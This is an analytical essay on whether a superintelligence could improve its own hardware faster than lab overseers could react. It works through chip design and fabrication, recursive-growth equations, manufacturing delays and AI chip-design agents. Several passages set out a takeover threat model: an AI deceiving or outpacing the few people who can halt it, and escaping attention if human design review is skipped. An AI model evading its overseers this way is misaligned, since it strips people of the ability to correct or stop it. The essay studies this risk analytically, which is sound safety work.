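# Could a superintelligence design advanced hardware too fast for a small group of humans to resist?

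## The claim, and how a chip gets made

A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, including engineering. AI systems run on specialised computer chips, thousands at a time, and more computing power has generally made them more capable. A superintelligence might therefore design a better chip, run on it, use the added power to design an even better one, and so on. Some writers on AI risk worry that an AI could gain great power this way before the people in a position to stop it had time to act. Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, lists ever-faster hardware as one of three ways human-level AIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. The other two are self-improving software and a breakthrough that lets AIs run on much less hardware.

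### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, which Stafforini quotes, Good remarked that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives a fuller version, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out that condition, but Gizmodo includes it.

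The step from the definition to better designs is hard to fault, since a machine that beats people at all intellectual work also beats them at design. But the argument doesn't establish how fast designs would improve. Each improvement might be smaller than the last, or harder to find. Good predicted, in a passage from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. The argument also covers only the design, and somebody or something still has to build the machine.

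That gap is small for software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. The gap is longer for hardware because it has to be made in factories.

### Four premises

The hardware version of the claim needs all of the following to be true:

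1. A superintelligence could design hardware far faster than people do.
2. Its designs could become working machines before people react.
3. Those machines would give it a large advantage.
4. The few people able to object early could not stop it.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a calculation relevant to design speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. If a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, each chain of operations could still do the work of a million spikes a second. At that rate, 10,000 times the biological one, the machine would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. The calculation illustrates what physics permits and is not a forecast about any particular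 AI.

Companies are already pursuing a modest form of this idea. Ricursive Intelligence, which builds AI for chip design, says it aims at "collapsing traditional design timelines" and having AI and its hardware improve each other. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified an AI chip in under two weeks from a human-written specification, though the design runs on a reprogrammable chip and has not yet been manufactured as its own chip.

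Each premise can fail while the others hold. If design takes an afternoon but manufacture takes months, people have months to respond. The hardware might also arrive quickly but fall far short of giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A chip that halves the cost of running an AI, for example, makes its owner richer but not dominant. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. That argument assumes a mind already superior to its opponents, so applying it to hardware also requires showing that better chips produce such a mind, or at least a much more powerful one. Finally, even chips that would give their owner a crushing advantage are no help if someone cancels the order before they are made.

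The claim is true only if every premise is true, so moderate doubts about each one make the whole claim unlikely. A reader who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are should give the whole claim about 24 per cent. Even if the claim is unlikely, superintelligence could still be dangerous, because an AI might gain power through software alone, on chips that people had already built.

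### Who the small group is

The small group consists of the engineers who watch a laboratory's systems, the managers above them and the directors who can order a halt. They would notice first and could act at once. Their access lets them shut down a running system, revoke its passwords or refuse to sign a purchase order within a day. But they cannot compel anyone outside their organisation, and a capable AI would need to deceive or outpace only a handful of people.

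States are slower to notice and to decide, but they can inspect premises, block exports and seize equipment. The chip industry has a different kind of control, because it physically handles every advanced chip. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 500 discrete stages in production and finds that no single company or country can perform every role. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US agency that administers export controls, estimated how much of each kind of work is done inside the United States: 47 per cent of research and development, 27 per cent of design, 12 per cent of wafer fabrication and under 2 per cent of assembly, testing and packaging. The staff of an American AI laboratory are therefore fairly near the design work but far from most of the factories.

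The small group cannot switch off a production line in Taiwan, but an AI that orders chips through ordinary channels depends on thousands of people outside the laboratory, any of whom may ask questions. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. It expects one that also needed better chip technology to spread power along the supply chain, to firms in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The small group's failure to stop an AI would therefore be less decisive if the AI also needed better chips than if it needed only better software.

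### One chip, from specification to data centre

In June, OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom unveiled a chip called Jalapeño. It is a useful example to follow because OpenAI's own models helped design it and OpenAI's models will run on it. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the process of taking a chip from idea to mass production into thirteen stages. In practice the stages overlap, and engineers sometimes return to earlier ones. For example, if a signal arrives too late in the finished layout, they may have to rework parts of the design they thought were settled.

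Chip design starts with a specification, which states the chip's purpose and sets targets for its speed, power use and area. Jalapeño is for inference, which means running trained models to answer users. Architects then divide the chip into blocks. Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of memory to keep the wait for data predictable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

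Engineers next describe each block in a hardware description language, which looks like program code. The description specifies how data moves between the chip's registers, its smallest stores, in each clock cycle. Usually only 20 to 30 per cent of this code is new, and the rest comes from licensed, ready-made blocks.

Engineers next verify the design, checking that it does what it should before anyone makes it. Wong and colleagues estimate that verification takes up to 70 per cent of a project's effort. Most of it is simulation, in which software runs the design on millions of random but valid inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. Because simulation can miss rare faults, engineers also use formal proof, which covers every possible input and so catches any violation of the property it checks. They keep it for critical parts because the proof software runs out of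 capacity on blocks that handle wide streams of data. They also use emulation, which loads the design onto large arrays of reprogrammable chips and runs it about a thousand times faster than simulation. This lets programmers start up an operating system on the emulated chip months before the real one exists.

Once the team has frozen the code, software translates it into logic gates, places the gates on the chip's surface and routes the wires between them. This stage, called physical design, ends with signoff, a last round of checks on timing, power and the factory's geometric rules. Chip design in the broad sense covers all the work from specification to finished layout. At tape-out, the designers send the layout to the manufacturer as a file.

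Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for a high-performance chip of its kind. The summary at the top of the company's announcement overstates this as "from design to production", since nobody has yet made a chip at tape-out. Until the physical work begins after tape-out, the product is information, and faster thinking or computing could in principle shorten almost every step.

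A fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, starts with masks, which are plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. A full set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, describes what happens to the wafer, a polished disc usually 300 millimetres across. Machines deposit a thin film on it and coat the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects light through the mask or off it, making the exposed resist soluble. A chemical developer washes that resist away, and etching cuts the exposed pattern into the film. At some steps the fab also fires ions into the silicon to change how well parts of it conduct.

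The cycle then repeats for the next layer. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and they all have to line up to within nanometres. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns. Older machines print the less critical layers.

A diamond saw cuts the finished wafer into separate chips, or dies. A speck of dust can ruin a die, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the remaining steps, in which workers test the dies, package the good ones, and test them again at extreme temperatures and voltages, called burn-in. Packaging once meant little more than adding a protective case with connectors. For an AI chip, it also means mounting the processor next to stacks of fast memory, which total 216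 gigabytes in Jalapeño.

Engineers test the first chips back from the fab and usually find faults. A corrected version, called a stepping, needs new masks and another trip through the fab. Wong and colleagues note that the first version rarely goes into production. By June 2026, samples of Jalapeño were running AI models in OpenAI's laboratory at their intended speed and power. The manufacturer Celestica builds the boards and racks around the chips, with 128 chips to a rack and 2,048 to a group of sixteen racks. OpenAI planned to install the first ones in data centres by the end of the year. The loop in the claim closes only after that installation, when an AI runs at scale on hardware that AI helped to design.

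### Three kinds of hardware progress

"Better hardware" can mean a new design, a new manufacturing process or more factories, and they make very different demands on the physical world.

Making a new design on an existing process requires the least change to manufacturing. A process, or node, is the full recipe of manufacturing steps for one generation of chips, and engineers design each AI chip for a particular process. The fab gives them a process design kit, a set of files that describe how its transistors and wires behave and which shapes it can print. A new design needs new masks, but the fab uses the same machines and recipe.

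The kit also leaves out the recipe, so even the largest customers never learn the temperatures or etching chemistry. Few companies both design and manufacture chips. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) names Intel as one of the exceptions, while Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom are "fabless" and leave manufacture to others. An AI with all of a fabless company's files could therefore produce new designs, but it would lack much of what it needed to improve the manufacturing process.

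Changing the process in an existing fab means introducing new transistor shapes, materials or steps, and often some new equipment. For Intel's 18A process, early customers had a preliminary design kit by September 2022, the production version followed in July 2024, and Intel launched its own first processors on 18A in January 2026. Preliminary kits are based on simulation, and later versions add measurements from real wafers. In a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a former Intel engineer made the same distinction between design and process, guessing that more computing power would shorten design cycles almost proportionally but would not speed up much of the experimentation behind a new process.

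Building more fabs increases the number of chips but doesn't necessarily make each chip better. It also takes the most physical work, since somebody has to construct the buildings and install the machines. Forethought groups designs and processes as "chip technology", because neither requires new factories, and calls factory building "chip production". Grunewald and Phenicie cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40 per cent of the growth in computing power used to train AI came from using more chips, about 27 per cent from better chips, and the rest from longer training runs. New factories may account for only part of that 40 per cent, because buyers can also get more chips from existing fabs by outbidding other customers.

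## The mathematics of chip designers who run on their own chips

Good's argument leaves open how quickly each design would follow the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, worked through a simple case in 2008 in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He starts from Moore's law, which he uses loosely to mean that computing speed doubles about every 18 months. He supposes that the engineers behind this progress are uploads (human minds running as software) who run on the chips their factories produce. Faster chips make the engineers think faster, so the next improvement arrives sooner.

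### An equation that reaches infinity

For human engineers, whose brains run at a constant speed, the model is

s = R(t) = eᵗ

Here t is calendar time, s is the speed of computers, and R is the research curve, which relates the amount of research to the speed it produces. Since e is about 2.718, s grows by that factor with each unit of time. If s doubles every 18 months, one unit is about 26 months.

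Yudkowsky then changes what R depends on. Chips improve because engineers think, experiment and build, so R should depend on the time the engineers experience, which he calls y. For people, y and t are the same, and past data can't tell the two versions apart. For uploads they differ, because engineers on chips of speed s experience s months in each calendar month. The rate at which y grows, written dy/dt, is therefore equal to s:

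dy/dt = s = R(y) = eʸ

The solution is

y = −ln(C − t)

The natural logarithm of x, written ln x, is the power to which e must be raised to give x. C is a constant that depends on the starting point, and it equals one unit of time if y is zero when t is zero. As t approaches C, the bracket shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, and y rises towards infinity. The time the engineers experience and the speed of their computers would both grow without limit within about 26 months.

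The reason is easier to see if the chips improve in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months' work in 9 months, the next in 4.5, and so on. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... approaches 36 months but never passes it. The continuous version ends sooner because the engineers benefit from each small improvement immediately, so even their first doubling takes only 13 months.

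Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had reached the same equation nine years earlier, with "world knowledge" in place of experienced time. He noted that the curve might look like an ordinary exponential at one stage, which would make it hard to recognise early. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes an older, related model. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, modelled a research community that spends a fixed yearly budget on machine researchers. Computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Suppose computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years, and the yearly budget buys, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community. The model then reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of the budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth more than 21.

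None of these writers expected a real machine to become infinitely fast. Sandberg compares the infinities to those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which show where a theory stops applying but don't discredit it elsewhere. An equation that goes to infinity could still correctly describe a thousandfold improvement before it fails.

### What the model leaves out

Yudkowsky called his scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It assumes that the engineers' sensors and robots speed up along with their minds, so that they don't have to wait for experiments, and that the rest of humanity, which buys the chips and pays for the factories, also runs on the chips. The model ignores physical limits on computing, and it covers only faster minds, though he thought smarter ones mattered more. He did show how it could include a period without progress. If the engineers ran at 64 times human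 speed, a stall lasting ten years of their time would take about eight weeks by the calendar.

He used the scenario to illustrate how a one-off gain differs from a loop that feeds itself. If someone gave the uploads chips from six doublings ahead, they would immediately progress 64 times faster. He guessed that giving the same chips to Intel's human engineers would change little.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in comments reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He called the model "extremely stark" and said it omitted things that even the simplest standard growth models include. He also pointed out that a loop in which each kind of growth helps the next doesn't have to accelerate. Yudkowsky had distinguished loops in which extra computing power speeds up progress "tremendously" from those in which it has "only small fractional effects". Hanson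 replied that he didn't know where the line between them lay or how to draw it in a realistic model.

Yudkowsky largely accepted the point about acceleration. He used "recursion" to mean taking a process that depends on time, y = F(t), and making its speed depend on its own output, dy/dt = F(y). The result depends on F, and if returns are weak enough, the recursive process is slower than the original. He said that most AIs would not take off. The objection about starkness is harder to answer. A chip industry needs a great deal of capital, and the equation accounts for it only through the assumption that everything else speeds up too.

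Progress can reach infinity in a finite time even with a weaker research curve than the one Moravec first assumed. He called his own exponential "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and he tried weaker assumptions. The infinity remained when computing speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but when speed grew in proportion to knowledge, progress became an ordinary exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the narrow range between these two cases. For example, if capability A grows at the rate A × log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite on every date.

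### Adding a wait for the factory

In all these equations, an improvement takes effect as soon as someone thinks of it, but a chip has to be manufactured first. This adds a physical delay, the part of a development cycle that faster thinking does not shorten.

Suppose that each doubling takes 12 months of thinking at the original speed and 6 months of physical work. The split is invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and real delays vary from chip to chip. The first doubling takes 18 months, as before. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 6 months of thinking and 6 of physical work, or 12 in all. The third takes 9 months, the fourth 7.5 and the fifth 6.75. In general, n doublings take

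24(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + 6n months

The first term is the time spent thinking, which never totals more than 24 months, however many doublings there are. The second is the time spent on physical work, which keeps growing, so speed never becomes infinite. Progress instead approaches a limit of one doubling every 6 months. That is still fast, since speed quadruples each year, compared with growing by a factor of about 1.6 at today's pace.

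The example starts with engineers who think at human speed, but a superintelligence might be far faster from the start. At 10,000 times human speed, the rate in the earlier transistor calculation, Yudkowsky's equation would reach infinity in about two hours if there were no physical delay. With the delay, five doublings take 30 months, nearly all of it spent waiting. Running on better chips saves such an AI less than an hour per design cycle.

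The table gives the time each version needs, rounded to whole months.

| Doublings | Gain in speed | Today's pace | All 18 months thinking | 12 thinking, 6 physical | Instant thinking, 6 physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 18 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 4× | 36 | 27 | 30 | 12 |
| 3 | 8× | 54 | 32 | 39 | 18 |
| 5 | 32× | 90 | 35 | 53 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 180 | 36 | 84 | 60 |

Ord proves that, in general, growth can't reach infinity by a definite date unless the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for self-improving software in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In their model, any fixed delay before an improvement takes effect, however short, prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time. A very short delay would still be little comfort, because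 nobody could intervene in a loop that takes a minute.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares this kind of delay to one in nuclear physics. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction couldn't grow without them. It therefore doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky suggests that the time needed to build new sensors and tools might slow a self-improving AI in the same way.

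By then he no longer expected faster hardware to matter much in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI would gain more from better algorithms and from spreading onto existing computers than from waiting for a factory to make new ones, and would turn to new chips only if its other ways of improving had run out. That makes the hardware version of the claim less likely to describe what happens.

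### Amdahl's law, and how far the delay can shrink

Computer engineers have known a limit of this kind since 1967, when Gene Amdahl described what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction f of the original time speeds up by a factor k, and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Even if k is infinite, the overall speedup is only 1/(1 − f). In the example above, thinking takes 12 of the 18 months, so f is two-thirds and the limit is 3. Thinking 32 times faster already gives a speedup of 2.8. The limit is much lower when the accelerated part is small. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) illustrates this with a hardware project in which writing candidate designs takes a fifth of the time. If AI writes them 20 times faster, the project finishes only 1.235 times faster, and infinite speed would give 1.25. The paper doesn't present the one-fifth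 figure as an estimate for real projects, and the accelerated fraction is larger if AI also speeds up specification, debugging or verification.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division between the part that gets faster and the part that doesn't, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out for computers. But physical work can get faster too. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that AI could speed up mainly cognitive research tasks about 100-fold and mainly physical ones about 25-fold. If the same figures held for chips, the 18-month cycle would take 11 days.

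The gains in biomedicine may not carry over to chip fabrication. Much of the gain in biomedicine comes from robots that work continuously and run many experiments in parallel, replacing people who do neither. Fabs are already heavily automated and run day and night. Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction between fields of research. In a laboratory that closes overnight, the researchers are mostly what limits progress, so faster researchers would speed it up. Astronomers already schedule every minute on their large telescopes, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. A fab is more like the telescope, though its customers may still lose time to queues and paperwork that an AI could remove.

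Yudkowsky's better reply is that effort moves to whatever is slowing progress. People have had little reason to build extremely fast tools, because slow human brains would still have been the limit. That changes once thinking takes almost no time. In the example, halving the physical work from 6 months to 3 would nearly double the rate of progress, while a further millionfold increase in thinking speed would achieve almost nothing. A superintelligence would therefore put its effort into the physical work. But Yudkowsky grants that building better tools takes much longer than rewriting an algorithm. So the delay is likely to shrink over several cycles, and the earliest cycles, when people have the most chance to react, would still run at close to the old speed.

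### Starting the next chip before the last one is finished

Chip companies start on their next product before the last one reaches customers, and an AI would too. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that real workflows are not serial, so a formula that assumes each job finishes before the next begins understates how much gets done. If making a chip takes 6 months and an AI sends a new design to the fab every month, then after the first 6 months new chips arrive monthly instead of twice a year.

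The wait for results is still 6 months. A design sent to the fab in July can use results from chips sent in January, but not from those sent in February, which are still in the fab. If each doubling depends on running or testing the chips before it, the AI has six overlapping lines of chips, each doubling every 6 months. The best available chip therefore also doubles every 6 months, no matter how many designs are in production. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), whose model also includes a feedback delay, similarly finds that as AI research in general gets faster, the delay becomes the limit.

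Overlap does allow more to happen during each wait. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with John Gustafson's 1988 law, which holds that extra processors let people do more work in the same time even when they can't finish a fixed job much sooner. An AI could send out twenty different designs at once and build on the best one. That might increase the improvement in each cycle, provided the AI could pay for twenty sets of masks and find a fab with the capacity to make all the designs.

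An AI would also save time wherever the next design does not depend on results from the last. With good enough simulations, it might design five generations of chips and manufacture only the fifth. But it would never run on the first four, so those chips could not help it design better ones, and all the improvement would come from the intelligence it already had.

### A few large steps

The limit of one doubling every 6 months assumes that each cycle only doubles chip speed. The delay limits how many cycles fit into a year, but not how much faster each cycle makes the chips. If one cycle made chips 32 times faster, an AI that thought almost instantly would achieve that gain in 6 months, instead of the 30 months needed for five doublings. Two such cycles would give it a thousandfold gain in a year. Even engineers who started at human speed would need only about 24 months for a thousandfold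 gain, compared with 84 if they doubled the speed each time.

Ord shows that growth can also be faster than any exponential despite a fixed delay, if the steps keep getting larger. In the delayed model of Li and colleagues, the total number of doublings eventually grows by a constant factor with each delay. They illustrate this with a factor of about 1.39, based on estimates for software research. With a 6-month delay, an AI that had achieved 10 doublings would have about 14 after six months and 19 after a year. Hardware research may well give lower returns.

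The case for large steps is that a superintelligence would think better than human engineers, as well as faster. *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates this with a chimpanzee, which could not do in 100 years what a person does in 95. A better mind might go directly to a design that human engineers would reach only after many generations of chips, or never. At 10,000 times human speed, it could also do 5,000 years of thinking during a 6-month wait. Human engineers may prefer modest changes partly because they can't check radical ones thoroughly. The former Intel engineer who commented on the essay guessed that much cheaper simulation would have led the company to far more radical designs.

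Hanson's best evidence against large steps is the career of Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and in 1968 demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he understood earlier than almost anyone what those tools would look like. Yet the team never became radically more productive and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions helped only slightly with the work of inventing, and that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips". That explains why the team's productivity didn't soar, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could do without the small insights. It would have to work them out by thought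 alone or get them from experiments, which take time.

Yudkowsky himself partly supports the idea that discoveries have to come in order. Intel could have hired twice as many researchers to bring out new generations twice as fast, but it did not. He infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others it had not yet made. Fast thinking would quickly produce the earlier discoveries that require only reasoning, but the rest require measurements of real devices. A design close to existing chips can rely on models that engineers have checked against working silicon. One meant to achieve a 32-fold gain probably has to rely on those models in conditions that nobody has measured, so its first version is more likely to fail and need to be manufactured again. The existing manufacturing process also limits how much design alone can improve a chip.

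So if gains can come in large steps, the limit on the long-run rate of progress no longer holds, but the AI still has to get through one physical delay on the hardware it already has, however good its first design is. If the gains come in doublings, people have five deliveries in which to notice what is happening before the AI has chips 32 times faster, but they have only one if the gains come all at once. Ord warns that larger jumps between AI systems would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones, and the same applies to the few people watching a laboratory's chip orders. They would have about 6 months to question a single order, and might not have seen an earlier case that gave them reason to.

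## How far AI can speed up chip design and verification

In the arithmetic so far, a fast enough mind finished its share of each cycle almost at once. But chip engineers also wait for software to simulate the circuit, lay it out and measure its timing, and thinking faster doesn't make that software run faster. The time needed to finish a design therefore depends on how much of the engineers' work an AI can take over and how long the software takes to run.

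### How a design agent works

A design agent is a language model, or several working together, with access to a chip designer's tools and a program that keeps it working towards a goal for hours or days. It writes the logic in a hardware description language, simulates it, reads the errors and corrects them. Once the tests pass, it runs the layout software and reads the timing report, and it often has to go back and change the logic as a result.

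Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe this loop in detail in *Design Conductor*. Their company, Verkor, had its agent build a processor for RISC-V, an open standard that defines the instructions a processor must carry out. The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the circuit one clock cycle at a time. It then wrote each module and tests for it. Finally, it ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with those of Spike, a program that imitates a correct RISC-V processor.

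One of these comparisons showed a wrong value in a register. The agent converted the simulator's record of every signal into a table and wrote short scripts to search it. It found that when a program jumped to a new address, the processor executed the instruction it had already fetched from the old address instead of discarding it. The agent wrote up the fault, changed the logic and ran the test again.

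In the later rounds of the loop, the agent worked on speed. A chip's clock can run no faster than its slowest signal path allows, and the length of a path depends partly on where the layout software puts the gates. The agent therefore ran several versions of the processor through layout before choosing one. A branch in the program took one clock cycle in some versions and two in others. The agent kept a one-cycle version after finding that it still met the clock target despite needing extra logic.

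Agents run easy checks often and demanding ones rarely. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents improving a processor ran 115 simulations, built 40 versions for an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) and ran only 4 tests on a physical board. A person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. Other systems need less supervision. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents: one plans and acts, one runs the checks, one diagnoses failures, and one condenses the history so that the important parts fit in the model's limited working memory. The agents turned a plain-language specification into a layout for a small RISC-V system without human intervention after the start, and the layout passed its final physical checks.

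### A processor in 12 hours and an accelerator in 80

Verkor gave its AI agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor that handles one instruction at a time in five stages, with a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz. Twelve hours later the agent had several finished layouts, the best of which reached 1.48 GHz. On CoreMark, a standard speed test, the processor scored about the same as the Celeron SU2300, a budget Intel chip that Krishna and colleagues date to 2011. Three years earlier, the system in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) had generated a processor in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. That processor performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a budget chip from 1991. A human team needed about 5,000 hours of work for an equivalent design.

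The comparison with the Celeron overstates the agent's achievement. Verkor tested the processor only in simulation and calculated its clock rate using ASAP7, an academic design kit for a realistic but imaginary 7-nanometre manufacturing process. The layout contains only the core, which is about as wide as a human hair. It has connections for caches, the fast memories that take up much of a commercial processor, but not the caches themselves. Five-stage processors are also standard textbook material. Some people in the industry pointed out that the models behind the agent had probably seen open RISC-V designs in training, an objection Verkor calls "specious".

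The agent also had weaknesses that an experienced engineer would not. It sometimes treated hardware code as if it ran line by line like ordinary software, and once concluded that fewer lines of code would shorten a signal path. When it missed a timing target, it began a major redesign before looking for simpler causes. It also needed a very exact specification. Without the 219-word specification's cap of 1.5 average clock cycles per instruction, it would sometimes have produced a much slower processor. Part of the design work was therefore done in the specification, before the 12 hours began.

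Verkor ran that test in December 2025. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), published in May, describes a harder task, for which Verkor rebuilt the agent around models released in April. Verkor asked it to design a chip that implements TurboQuant in hardware. TurboQuant, which Google announced on 24 March, is a method for compressing the memory in which a language model keeps its running context. Verkor gave the agent the TurboQuant papers, an existing software version and about a page of instructions. In 80 hours, the agent worked out the architecture, wrote and tested the logic, and produced a layout for a large FPGA with thousands of arithmetic units running at 125 MHz. Verkor knew of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent is unlikely to have copied the design.

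The new version corrected the main faults of the old one. It could write its own specification from a concept, and it made sensible trade-offs between parts of the design. For example, signals between the FPGA's four dies are slow, so the agent planned from the start to fit the accelerator on three dies with few crossings. When the engineers changed the timing target after it had produced a first design, the kind of late change human teams dread, it restructured large parts of the design to meet the new one. The agent still had odd habits, such as spending 20 minutes rechecking a whole design to answer a simple question about it.

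Krishna and colleagues say that the new agent handles tasks 80 times larger than the old one could. Leading commercial chips are much larger still. They say such a chip costs over $400 million to bring to market and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. They expect agents under expert guidance to cut the time to 3 to 6 months. Verkor builds such agents, so its forecast may be generous, but customers and competitors are acting on the same expectation. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reports that Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, planned to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese investment newsletter's survey of the field, says that AI is already shortening design cycles from 18 to 24 months to less than a year, with OpenAI's Jalapeño as its main example.

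Verkor found that human review had become the main bottleneck. This matters for the small group because reviewers are among the few people who see a design before it is sent out for manufacturing. An AI that wanted to avoid attention would benefit if its owners skipped the review to save time, and careful review will seem like a bigger waste of time as agents get faster.

### How often agents succeed

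Verkor published four designs chosen from a larger set of tests and gave no failure rate, so benchmarks provide better evidence on reliability. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) gave six agents 24 digital and 9 analogue tasks, each running from a specification to a physical layout. Separate software then tested whether the circuit worked and calculated its performance from the finished wiring. In 396 runs, 25.0 per cent of the digital submissions and 35.2 per cent of the analogue ones qualified. If each agent tried each task twice, as the total suggests, that is 72 of 288 digital submissions and 38 of 108 analogue ones.

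Many runs failed because the agents did not foresee how a change at one stage would affect another. For instance, adding a register to a slow path lets the clock run faster but delays the result by a cycle, which can break a block designed to receive it earlier. Agents also reached valid layouts, kept optimising them, and ended up with something worse. In other runs they diagnosed a fault correctly but failed to repair it.

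Some of these problems should be fairly easy to fix. Software that saves every valid design and submits the best one would stop agents from throwing good work away. Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026), in *Special Research Session*, likewise suggest that the remaining obstacles to automating research on chip-design tools lie mostly in the system around the model, including its memory and verification methods. A shortage of examples may be harder to overcome because, as Huxiu points out, most real designs stay inside the companies that made them. That may help explain why agents do worse at hardware than at software, where models can learn from vast amounts of public code. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6 per cent on a deliberately difficult benchmark that Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released in October 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia and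 ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

A 25 per cent success rate is less of an obstacle if software can reject the failures automatically. Ten independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one valid design 94 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task will probably misunderstand it again. But trying again requires only computing power, and an AI with a data centre could run the attempts in parallel.

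A chip design can be valid but still poor. *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (2026), by a team at the chip-design company Nova Silicon, tested agents on a single real design. Floorplanning means arranging a chip's large blocks before the software places the small logic between them. This design had 99 large blocks filling 71 per cent of an L-shaped area, leaving the rest for more than 200,000 smaller components and their wiring. Google researchers had applied machine learning to the same kind of problem in a 2021 *Nature* paper. Their method became known as AlphaChip, and its creators later founded Ricursive Intelligence.

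The Nova Silicon team scored each layout out of 100 with the formula

Q = 100 × c^0.35 × t^0.50 × l^0.10 × s^0.05

Here c stands for wiring congestion, t for timing, l for total wire length and s for the area of the small logic. Each lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Because the formula multiplies the terms, several good features can't make up for one terrible one. A layout that is perfect except for a congestion score of 0.1 scores only 45.

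| Designer | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer (one earlier layout) | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Nova Silicon's own system | 58.0 | 81.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose agent | 31.2 | 64.8 |

Nova Silicon wrote the test and built the top-scoring AI system, so the ranking of the two AI systems is somewhat suspect. The gap between both systems and the engineer is harder to dismiss. On congestion, the engineer's layout scored 94, while GPT-6 Astra's layouts averaged 14. Astra's layouts fitted the blocks into the available area but left too little room for wires in some places, a fault that shows up only when later software tries to connect everything.

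These failures show how far current agents have to improve, but they don't limit what a superintelligence could do, because it would by definition do at least as well as the engineer. A superintelligence is more likely to be limited by work that even a perfect designer would have to leave to computers, and most of that work is verification.

### Why checking can take longer than designing

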